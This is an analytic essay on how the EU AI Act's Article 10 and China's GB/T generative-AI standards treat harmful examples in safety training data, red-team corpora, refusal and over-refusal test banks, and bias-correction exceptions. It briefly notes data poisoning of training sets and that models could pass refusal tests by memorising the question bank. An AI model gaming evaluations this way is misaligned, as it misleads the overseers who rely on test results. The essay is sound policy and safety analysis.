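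The amended text is in the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition with a short summary. Paragraph 2 is about managing data. Providers have to record where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, state what the data should measure, look for harmful biases and reduce them, and identify gaps. Paragraph 3 has the quality criteria. Judged against the system's intended purpose, every dataset used to train, validate or test it has to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be complete and contain no errors, but only "to the best extent possible". They also need "appropriate statistical properties", including with regard to the people the system will assess. Under paragraph 4, data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires. (A former paragraph 5, on using sensitive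 personal data to detect bias, has given way to a new Article 4a, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment extends the legal basis for this.)

The Commission's original proposal lacked the qualifiers in paragraph 3. It required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) called those goals unrealistic and incompatible with basic statistical concepts in machine learning. The final law is much less strict. But the Commission's online summary, which isn't legally binding, also leaves out the qualifiers, so anyone who reads only the summary will think that the data must be "free of errors".

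### What general-purpose models have to do instead

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A language model becomes part of an AI system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission gives them until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

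Article 53 requires the providers of these models to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties but must still publish the summary. Under a recital (one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act), the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections. A developer could therefore name WildJailbreak as a source without mentioning that just over half of its records are harmful requests.

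Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the provider can find and reduce risks. This testing needs harmful prompts, so the Act effectively requires these companies to have a red-team corpus. The Act doesn't set quality criteria for that corpus like those in Article 10.

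It is a little odd that Article 10 applies to a company that fine-tunes a recruitment tool on a few thousand labelled insults, but not to a developer that pretrains a general-purpose model on billions of tokens of raw forum posts.

The two sets of rules often apply to the same product. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank on a compliance checklist for recruitment systems that use another company's model to read CVs and score applicants. The company that builds the finished system must meet the high-risk requirements, even though it didn't make the model. (A company that makes both the model and the system has both sets of duties.) To prove compliance, the builder needs technical information that only the model's maker has, and Punzi and colleagues warn that the maker's secrecy can leave gaps in the evidence.

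It is also unclear whether Article 10 covers the original model's training data in such a case. Paragraph 1 covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". Read broadly, this could include the original model's pretraining corpus, which the recruitment company has never seen. A narrower reading would include only the datasets the company uses itself. Paragraph 6 limits the criteria to test data when the development of a system involves no training, and a company that uses a finished model unchanged might argue that this paragraph applies to it. A company that fine-tunes the model can't make that argument about its fine-tuning data.

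### Errors, relevance and completeness

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model to interview job applicants by text message and rank them. Its training data contains 196,000 ordinary messages and 4,000 harmful ones. The harmful messages include insults, threats, attempts to manipulate the ranking, and false claims about employment law, such as a claim that applicants must always reveal a pregnancy. Each comes with a label and a suitable reply, such as a refusal or a correction. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

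The Act doesn't define an error, but recital 67 applies the criteria to datasets "including the labels", which suggests judging a text and its label together. On that basis, a record that labels the claim about pregnancy "false" is correct, and one that labels it "true" contains an error. A reply in which the chatbot repeats the claim to an applicant as fact would also be an error.

This only works if the label reaches the model. If the company's software dropped the labels and replies and trained the model to predict the claims alone, the dataset on file would be accurate, but the model would learn falsehoods. In the experiments with invented facts, warning a model after training barely changed its answers, so this mistake might be hard to repair.

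Labels for abuse are harder to check. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a dataset is free of errors without a good idea of the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. A lawyer can supply the correct answer about pregnancy, but for insults there may be no correct answer, and even the trained annotators of WildGuardMix often disagreed about which responses were harmful. The words "to the best extent possible" therefore matter, because the company can't prove that every label is right. It can, however, have several people label each message, record their disagreements and recheck the borderline cases.

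Some labelling errors are also worse than others. Kretschmer and colleagues distinguish errors that bias a model's results from errors that only make them more variable. If annotators mislabel a few messages at random, the chatbot becomes somewhat less reliable for everyone. If they regularly mistake one dialect for abuse, as toxicity filters do, the chatbot may turn away people who speak it. The company would then also have a problem under paragraph 2, which requires providers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

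Relevance depends on which harmful messages the company picks. A recruitment chatbot will receive insults and attempts to cheat, but far fewer requests for help with cybercrime, so a company that copied the whole of WildJailbreak would struggle to justify many of the records as relevant. Paragraph 4 adds a reason to collect examples locally, because prompts that GPT-4 wrote in English may have little in common with what angry applicants write to a warehouse operator in Poland.

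The completeness criterion in paragraph 3 is an argument for keeping harmful messages. "Complete" is vague, since it could mean that a dataset contains one fact about everybody or every fact about one person. A more practical test is whether the data covers the situations the system will handle. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, asked four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research to name the risks behind the Act's high-risk requirements. One label for the quality criteria in paragraph 3 was "Incomplete data". The company would create this risk if it deleted every hostile message.

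### Why a representative sample isn't enough

Representativeness is the hardest criterion for a safety dataset, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 from applicants is harmful. A random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about 20 harmful ones, far too few for training. If those were spread over 13 equally common categories, the number in WildGuardMix, each category would have 1.5 examples on average, and the chance of a particular category having none would be

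e^(−20/13) ≈ 0.21

so two or three categories would typically be missing. To collect 1,000 harmful messages, the number Lu and colleagues used for refusal training, the company would need a sample of about a million.

The company therefore has to add harmful messages on purpose. They make up 2% of its training data, 20 times the real rate. That is fine for training, but a test set with an artificial mix can be very misleading.

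Suppose the company also trains a classifier that catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The share of its flags that are right, its precision, is

precision = pr / [ pr + (1 − p)f ]

where p is the share of messages that are harmful, r is the share of harmful messages it catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it flags.

| | Real use | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
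| Messages | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful messages | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,998 | 20 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 97.9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but nearly all its flags are right on the balanced test set, while in real use it wrongly flags 21 harmless messages for every harmful one it catches. In recruitment, each of those mistakes could deny somebody an interview. At least half of the flags would be right in real use only if the classifier flagged no more than about 0.1% of harmless messages.

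A representative test set has the opposite weakness. It measures false alarms well, because nearly all of its messages are harmless, but 20 harmful messages are too few to measure how many the classifier misses. A classifier that caught 19 of the 20 would score 95%, but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. Kretschmer and colleagues describe the same problem for people who oversee AI systems by checking samples of their output. The outcomes that matter most are often rare, so even a representative sample may contain hardly any.

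The company needs two test sets, a sample of real messages to measure false alarms and a collection with hundreds of harmful messages to measure misses. It can then use the formula to estimate precision in real use.

It can also correct for the unusual mix in the training data. A classifier trained on too many harmful messages overestimates the chance that a new message is harmful, and the correction is

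real odds = classifier's odds × [ p / (1 − p) ] / [ q / (1 − q) ]

where q is the share of harmful messages in the training data and p is again their share in real use. Suppose q is one half and the classifier gives a message a 95% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 19 to 1. With p at 1 in 1,000, the real odds are 19 × 0.001, or about 0.019 to 1, and the chance that the message is harmful is only 1.9%.

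The correction works only if both the harmful and the harmless messages in the training data resemble real messages of the same kind. For a safety dataset, "sufficiently representative" could therefore sensibly mean that each group matches its real counterpart, even if the ratio between the groups differs from real use. The wording of Article 10 allows this reading, since it calls for "appropriate" statistical properties and not for the same proportions as in real use.

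### Does a combination of datasets solve the problem?

The last sentence of paragraph 3 allows providers to meet the criteria with a combination of datasets. The company's 4,000 harmful messages are neither complete nor representative of what applicants write, but they don't have to be if the combined dataset, which includes 196,000 ordinary messages, is both.

Even so, ordinary messages can't make up for wrong labels in the harmful set. They also don't bring the combined data close to the real proportions, because the company would need 4 million messages in total to reduce the harmful share to 1 in 1,000. A regulator who took "representative" to mean matching proportions could still object.

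The Act also doesn't specify which datasets can be assessed together. Combining several training sets seems natural, but letting a good test set compensate for a bad training set would make little sense, because a model learns nothing from its test set. The company might also want to count the safety data that the original model's developer used, but it can't describe data it has never seen.

### Two readings of "intended purpose"

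Whether the harmful messages belong in the data depends mainly on the system's "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Because this is the purpose of the system, not of the dataset, the company can't justify including the messages just by saying it collected them for safety training. It has to show that dealing with hostile applicants is part of what its recruitment chatbot is for.

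On a strict reading, messages from people who abuse the chatbot seem to fall outside Article 10's test. The best argument for this comes from Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks from both a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 10 mentions only the intended purpose, and the Act defines misuse as use that doesn't accord with that purpose.

Regulators also have practical reasons to be strict. If a provider could excuse any abusive text by calling it safety data, the quality criteria would be much weaker. The experiments with insecure code showed that bad examples can damage a model's behaviour on subjects far from their own. A strict regulator might tell the company to fine-tune its chatbot on ordinary applications and block abuse with a separate classifier, but that classifier would be part of the same system, so the same question would apply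 to its training data.

A purposive reading starts from the law's aims, which EU courts consider alongside its wording and context. One of the Act's stated aims is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to have defences against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. A developer can hardly build or test such defences without examples of those inputs.

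The strongest argument against the strict reading is in Article 10 itself. Paragraph 2(h) requires providers to identify data gaps "that prevent compliance with this Regulation", which includes Articles 9 and 15, and to work out how to address them. If the chatbot can't cope with manipulative messages because its training data has none, that is such a gap. On the strict reading, Article 10 would then require the company to address the gap while ruling out the obvious way to do it, which is to add manipulative messages to the data.

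The purposive reading is more convincing. The argument from Article 9 relies on what the abusive applicant is doing, but the intended purpose depends on what the company wants its chatbot to do in response. Even if the applicant is misusing the chatbot, the company still intends it to decline politely and carry on with the interview, and can write this into the instructions and technical documentation that define the intended purpose.

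Even under this reading, the company would have to explain why it needs 4,000 harmful messages rather than 400, where they came from, and how it checked the labels. The dataset should also include harmless messages that resemble the harmful ones, such as one from an applicant who describes being threatened in a previous job, because a chatbot that refused to talk to that person would fail at its main purpose.

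No court or regulator has ruled on whether Article 10 allows harmful examples in safety training data, and no official guidance addresses the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the requirements for those systems.

### The unfinished European standard

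Most companies will probably follow a technical standard rather than argue about what "intended purpose" means. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that companies may use to show that they comply with the Act. These include two drafts, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias. VDE, a German engineering association, expects these two to be companies' first choice for meeting the data rules.

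Neither draft is finished. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that the working group hoped to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before a public consultation. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed them as under development. The consultation could change them considerably. A related standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote, though CEN and CENELEC have since published it.

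The German standards body DIN says on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, that prEN 18284 will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness in training, validation and test data. The draft text is confidential, but the head of the working group, Davenport (2025), published an outline of an early version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The outline has separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, which include labels. This structure suits safety data because an assessor could accept an insult as raw data and check separately whether its label is right.

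Both chapters cover "poisoned" material. *prEN 18282* (2026), a notice from the Finnish standards body SFS about a draft cybersecurity standard, describes data poisoning as an attack that tries to manipulate the training dataset. An insult that the company added and labelled itself is not an attack, although an automated scan might not distinguish the two. Poisoning is a more serious risk in a red-team corpus from outside the company, because someone could have deliberately mislabelled part of it.

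Davenport also lists "semantic independence of testing data", which presumably means test items shouldn't just be reworded training items. WildJailbreak might not pass, since its training and test requests came from the same process.

The ETUC newsletter describes the bias standard as covering bias that the provider or user of a system did not intend, in line with their specifications. The company could therefore argue that a deliberate surplus of harmful messages isn't bias under the standard, provided that its specifications mention the surplus and the reason for it. Mislabelled dialect would still count as bias because the company didn't intend it.

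None of the headings in the outline refers to harmful content or safety training. If the final standard doesn't either, companies will have to work out for themselves how the general measures apply.

### ISO/IEC 5259

Until the European standard is ready, companies can use ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) contains a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting the results. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but has no detailed process, methods or metrics. DIN (2025) lists a German edition of this part as a European standard. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes a process for ensuring data quality, including common approaches to labelling training data.

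The part on labelling is probably the most useful to the recruitment company, because the case for its 4,000 harmful messages depends heavily on correct labels. VDE describes the series as operational guidance for data governance. Following it would give the company orderly records to show a regulator, but wouldn't settle how Article 10 applies to harmful text.

### The people who have to apply the rules

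Two studies from 2026 suggest that companies will find this hard even with ordinary data. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 180 data practitioners in the EU and found crucial gaps between their practices and what regulators expect. The practitioners needed better-integrated tools for checking data and closer cooperation between technical and legal staff.

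Wang and colleagues also report that researchers commonly define data quality as "fitness for use", so it depends on the task. This is close to the purposive reading of Article 10. The 4,000 harmful messages are good data for teaching a chatbot to recognise abuse but unsuitable for teaching it how to address applicants.

Wang and Groth interviewed practitioners and found that technical and legal teams were often unsure who was responsible for what, and that they did much of their data quality work in reaction to audits. The practitioners wanted to know which steps, records and checks would count as sufficient evidence. Wang and Groth also asked them about hypothetical cases involving bias, datasets of unclear origin and audit preparation. None of the cases involved harmful content, but unclear origin is a familiar problem for teams that reuse each other's red-team corpora.

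Schnitzer and colleagues divided the Act's high-risk section into 87 requirements and found that most concern organisational processes and documentation, while only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. The recruitment company should therefore record why it needs each kind of harmful message when it collects them. If it waits for an audit, its staff may find it easier to delete the messages than to justify keeping them, and the next version of the chatbot would be worse at handling abuse.

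## China's five per cent limit and its required question banks

China's national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services sets a numerical limit on harmful text in training data, which Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does not. Developers may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard also calls for developers to write thousands of test questions about such content, and suggests using test questions to train their models.

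The standard, GB/T 45654, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It has two companion standards, one on training data (GB/T 45652) and one on annotation (GB/T 45674), which includes labelling data and writing answers for models to imitate. All three took effect on 1 November 2025, according to MLex's *China introduces three national standards for generative AI services* (2025). The main standard's drafters include government institutes and companies it applies to, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

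The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, not a mandatory one, as Tech Jack Solutions notes. Companies still have a good reason to follow it, because it supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion. Its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), tells companies to submit a safety assessment when they register. (TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.)

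### How the source test works

A developer tests each source twice. A source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. Before collecting data, the developer takes a random sample from the source. If more than 5% of the content is illegal and unhealthy, the developer may not collect data from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data from each source and discards any source over the limit. The developer can check samples by hand, with keyword lists or with classifiers.

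The standard sets no minimum size for these samples, although the size strongly affects whether a source passes. Suppose 8% of a website's pages are harmful. The site would pass about 18% of the time with a random sample of 100 pages, because the sample would contain five or fewer harmful ones. With a sample of 1,000 pages, it would almost never pass. An outside assessor mostly checks paperwork. The suggested method is to review at least 10% of the developer's records, including what the developer did about sources over the limit.

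"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly refers to the 29 risks in the first four groups of this table. The fifth group concerns the model's answers and doesn't count towards the 5% limit.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
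| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

All 29 risks count equally toward the five per cent limit. A foreign newspaper's archive with no abuse in it would fail if 6% of its articles harmed China's national image, while a forum with threats in 4% of its posts and no other problems would pass.

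None of the risks mentions weapons. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the requirements in the final standard don't repeat this. Weapons instructions could still count as promotion of terrorism or as "other content" that the law prohibits.

### A toxic forum in a mostly clean corpus

Besides passing the source test, the developer must filter all its training data to remove illegal and unhealthy information. The standard suggests two checks on the result. In one, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. In the other, keyword lists or classifiers scan at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

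The 5% limit therefore applies only to admitting a source. The limits for the whole corpus are 4% when people check and 2% when software does. The standard doesn't explain the difference, but software misses subtle harm, so a corpus where software finds 2% may contain as much harm as one where people find 4%.

Suppose a developer wants to build a corpus of a million documents, 3% of them from an almost wholly toxic forum. (The numbers are invented.)

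| | Documents | Harmful documents | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 30,000 | 28,500 | 95% |
| Everything else | 970,000 | 4,850 | 0.5% |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 33,350 | 3.3% |

Less than 5% of the corpus as a whole is harmful, and it would almost certainly pass the manual check even without filtering. The forum fails the source test by a wide margin, so the developer can't use any of it, including the 1,500 harmless posts. The mixtures in the 4chan experiment would presumably fail for the same reason.

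Rewriting the posts wouldn't help either. SafeLM's developers turned harmful web pages into lessons, but the first Chinese test applies before data is collected, so a developer could rewrite harmful pages only if they came from mostly clean sources.

Conversely, if every source were exactly 5% harmful, each would pass the source test, but the combined corpus would fail the 4% limit unless the filter removed enough of the harmful text.

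The result depends heavily on what counts as one source. If somebody else had published the million documents in the table as an open-source dataset, that dataset would be the source, and it would pass at 3.3%. A developer who copied the same posts from the forum's website would fail. The standard closes part of this gap by treating material from a list of links as material the developer collected itself. In every case, the developer must still filter the text before training.

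The companion standard on training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), makes the definition harder to apply. It repeats the 5% limit, which was missing from the 2024 draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. It also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources per type, so a corpus drawn from millions of websites could not comply if each website counted as a source. A whole web crawl may have to count as one source, but then a toxic forum within it could easily go unnoticed.

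### Keyword lists, classifiers and question banks

The standard also describes the tools a developer needs to find harmful content and test a model's answers. In the table, "the main 17 risks" are the eight violations of socialist core values and the nine kinds of discrimination.

| Tool | Minimum size | Required coverage | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 | 200 for each violation of core values, 100 for each kind of discrimination | None |
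| Classifiers | None | All 31 risks | None |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | 50 for each of the main 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the main 17 risks | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | At most 5% refused |

Developers should update the keyword list every week, and the content-test and refusal questions every month. For an assessment, they draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the content-test bank and at least 300 from each of the other two banks.

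Most of these numbers appeared in the main text of the 2024 document. The final standard keeps the 5% source limit and the 90% pass rate for answers in its main text, but moves most of the other figures to an appendix "for reference". It also omits two earlier rules. One barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and the other required companies that build on someone else's model to choose a registered one.

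Under the standard, a question bank is "representative" if it has enough questions on every risk, however rare the risk is in real use. This avoids the difficulty that rare messages cause under the European criteria.

The questions a chatbot should answer guard against over-refusal. They cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that refused to discuss politics would fail. They serve the same purpose as the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones. The standard also limits risky content in the chatbot's answers, including anything that harms the national image.

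The two refusal thresholds look demanding, and Beam fell short of both on Reflection's own tests. The comparison is rough because developers often choose difficult test prompts, whereas the Chinese standard requires refusals only for questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and requires answers to all others.

A high pass rate may also overstate a model's safety. The standard suggests training a model on a bank of risky test questions and then testing it again. It doesn't tell developers to keep the training and test questions separate, so a model could pass partly because it has memorised the questions. Updating the bank monthly helps only if the next test uses enough new questions.

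### Does the limit cover refusal and classifier data?

GB/T 45654 defines training data as "All data that serve directly as input for model training". A note adds that this includes data for both pretraining and "optimization training" (fine-tuning), so refusal data counts as training data.

It is less clear whether the rules cover classifier data. A classifier is a model and its labelled examples are input for its training, so the definition covers them if read literally. But the note mentions only the two stages of building a generative model, and GB/T 45652 is explicitly about data for generative AI. A company could reasonably argue that examples used only to train a separate classifier fall outside the rules.

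Neither the source test nor the duty to filter has a written exception for safety data. WildJailbreak would count as a source because it is an open-source dataset, and it would far exceed the five per cent limit if its harmful requests count as illegal and unhealthy information.

Many of these requests may not count towards the five per cent limit. The political risks on the list are mostly acts, such as inciting, promoting or spreading something, and a user who asks for propaganda hasn't spread any. This argument is weaker for a request that contains a slur or defames somebody. It doesn't apply to the hate speech needed to train a classifier, because the list covers any text with discriminatory content.

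Other parts of the standard make little sense unless developers may keep harmful examples. The standard recommends fine-tuning on "safety data annotation", which it defines as annotation that makes a model's answers safer. At least one reviewer must approve each item, and developers should store this data separately.

The standard's rules on annotated data are the best evidence for an implied exception. If a batch of ordinary annotated data contains illegal and unhealthy information, the developer must discard the whole batch. The standard has no such rule for safety data, presumably because that data is expected to contain harmful content.

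GB/T 45652 is harder to reconcile with this reading. After filtering, fine-tuning data must contain no known risk content, and the standard makes no exception for refusals. An assessor checks this on a sample of at least 1,000 items or 10% of the data. Data for alignment must also conform to human values or ethics. A threat paired with a refusal could meet that requirement if the assessor judges the two together, but not if the assessor judges the threat alone. European law is similarly unclear about whether to judge a text together with its label.

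The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft annotation standard, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), handles harmful examples much better. It requires prompts that cover the main risks but bans risky content from the answers a model should imitate. In preference data, only the preferred answer has to be free of risky content. In the draft's example, a question about running a red light, the preferred answer explains why it is dangerous and the rejected one gives advice on doing it.

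This fits the experimental evidence that harmful text is most damaging in the answers a model learns to produce. The draft also voids a whole batch of annotated data if more than 5% of its safety items break the annotation rules, the same percentage used to limit harmful content in a source.

The draft recommends that safety items make up at least 30% of annotated fine-tuning data, compared with 1.6% for Beam's safety copy. Such a high share could cause a lot of over-refusal unless many of the items were harmless but resembled harmful ones, which the draft doesn't require. The 30% and 5% figures come from the draft and may have changed in the final version, *GB/T 45674-2025*, which still has separate sections on checking ordinary and safety annotation.

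### Truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity

The standards build on the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which China's internet regulator and other agencies issued in 2023. Unlike the standards, the Measures are binding. They require companies to take effective steps to improve their training data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, but they don't require the data to be perfect.

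GB/T 45654 repeats these four qualities only in its rules for ordinary annotation. Its rules for safety annotation instead require coverage of the risks. This is sensible because examples of harmful text, such as insults, can't be expected to be objective.

GB/T 45652 doesn't make the same distinction. It requires developers to assess the truthfulness of all their pretraining and fine-tuning data, and to check fine-tuning data for false knowledge. It doesn't specify whether an assessor should read a false claim together with its correction. The debunked claims that Raza and colleagues used to make models more truthful should pass if they are read with their corrections, but an assessor who read the claims alone would have to reject every one.

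For diversity, the main standard calls for several sources in each language and, where developers use foreign data, a reasonable combination of foreign and domestic sources. But a toxicity filter can still remove most of the minority-dialect text from a corpus with a hundred sources.

### Evidence on compliance

Most of the evidence concerns what Chinese chatbots refuse, which is much easier for outsiders to observe than what developers filter. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 report that the internet regulator requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. These figures are at least ten times the standard's minimums. About half of the prompts to refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

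They also cite *Financial Times* reporting from 2024 that Chinese companies filter out problematic information and compile sensitive keywords. Its journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Presumably a separate filter caught the answer. If so, neither data filtering nor refusal training had stopped the model from writing it.

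None of this shows whether developers keep to the 5% source limit. Under the 2024 document, a company can assess itself if the people responsible sign the report. If the company fails a requirement, it can explain why and describe its plan to comply, and the overall result becomes "partially met". The document doesn't specify whether a company with that result can still register its service.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the final standard, also says in its introduction to the translation that it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. A company that releases a new model every few weeks has little time to sample every source twice.

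### Who defines harm?

Ball and Hackemann argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Data filters, refusal training and output classifiers work for any purpose, so whoever defines harm decides whether they protect people or silence them. The Chinese standard, for example, applies the same filters and tests to ethnic hatred and to content that harms the national image. In its introduction to the 2024 draft on training data, CSET says the draft's idea of safety includes "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule".

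The methods differ in how deeply they change a model. A company can quickly add an output filter, but the information it blocks remains in the model. Filtering the pretraining corpus changes the model most deeply, so it could appeal to a government that wanted a model to contain no information about a massacre, just as it appeals to developers worried about weapons. But a widely discussed event would be harder to remove than an obscure technique.

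Models can also give censored answers that their developers never intended. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models did this when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, apparently because Chinese government censorship had shaped the text available in that language.

One could reply that every filter needs someone to define harm, and that an American company that removes pornography or weapons instructions also imposes its judgement on users. Ball and Hackemann accept that all alignment suppresses or changes some output. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals or endanger vulnerable users. They also give examples of political pressure outside China, including Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok to make it reflect his views.

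The reply is correct, but some definitions are still more acceptable than others. Ball and Hackemann call it misuse when a definition violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users. Removing instructions for a biological weapon is easy to defend by that test, unlike removing peaceful criticism of a government. Hate speech is a harder case because countries disagree about what counts as hate speech.

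Ball and Hackemann also want developers to open their alignment methods and data to independent auditors. The Chinese standard is in one respect more transparent than many Western developers, because its risk categories and pass rates are public. But the source test combines all 29 risks into a single percentage, so a website's score of 7% doesn't show whether the problem was threats, pirated books or political criticism. Reporting the share for each risk separately would let an auditor distinguish filtering for safety from political filtering.

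## Legal exceptions for handling barred data

Neither Article 10 nor the Chinese standard has an explicit exception for harmful examples used in safety training. Lawmakers have written exceptions in two other areas where a safeguard needs restricted data. The EU lets developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems. The UK plans to let authorised people test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material, which is illegal even to possess.

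### Article 4a: sensitive data for correcting bias

A company can't tell whether its classifier wrongly flags one ethnic group's messages more often than another's unless it knows who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of this information because ethnicity is one of the "special categories" of personal data, which also include political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation.

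The AI Act's original exception, Article 10(5), never took effect. It was part of the high-risk rules, and the amendments deleted it days before those rules were due to start. Its replacement, Article 4a, is among the Act's general provisions, so developers presumably don't have to wait for the high-risk rules to use it.

The full text is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, and a second copy, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, matches it. A company may process sensitive data only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

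- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
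- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

These conditions are essentially the same as in the old paragraph. The main change is who may use the exception. *Recital 70* of the original Act mentions only high-risk systems, and the old paragraph covered only their providers. Paragraph 2 of Article 4a extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models.

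This could help developers make toxicity filters fairer. A filter for a pretraining corpus isn't normally a high-risk system, so under the old paragraph its developer could not have relied on the exception to check whether the filter deletes more text by Black authors. The new paragraph allows this check if the bias is likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Paragraph 2 doesn't require developers to make the check.

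The EU's data protection authorities were wary of the extension. According to the National Law Review, they advised in January 2026 that the processing should remain strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards. The final text includes the words "strictly necessary" in both paragraphs.

Those words should also limit how much data a company collects. Suppose the recruitment company suspects that its classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless messages from one ethnic group and 2% from everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

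n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

harmless messages from each side of the comparison, each from a different applicant. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, the company would have to ask nearly 23,000 people about their ethnicity to find enough members. That is a lot of sensitive data for one check, but the company would still struggle to justify asking a million applicants.

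Real abusive messages often reveal the target's religion, health or sexual orientation. A company could use them under Article 4a to correct a biased classifier, but the article doesn't cover refusal training, so the company would need another legal basis to use them to teach its chatbot to decline abuse.

### Authorised testing in the UK

Child sexual abuse material is a harder problem because the law punishes mere possession. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that it is illegal in the UK to create, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones. A developer who tests an image generator's safeguards by requesting an illegal image may commit an offence if the generator produces it.

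The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) says that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material. As a result, they can't find out when their safeguards fail. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that providing a generative model can also expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk if users abuse it.

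Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a UK government minister, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The purpose of the testing must be to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether the technology can be used to create it.

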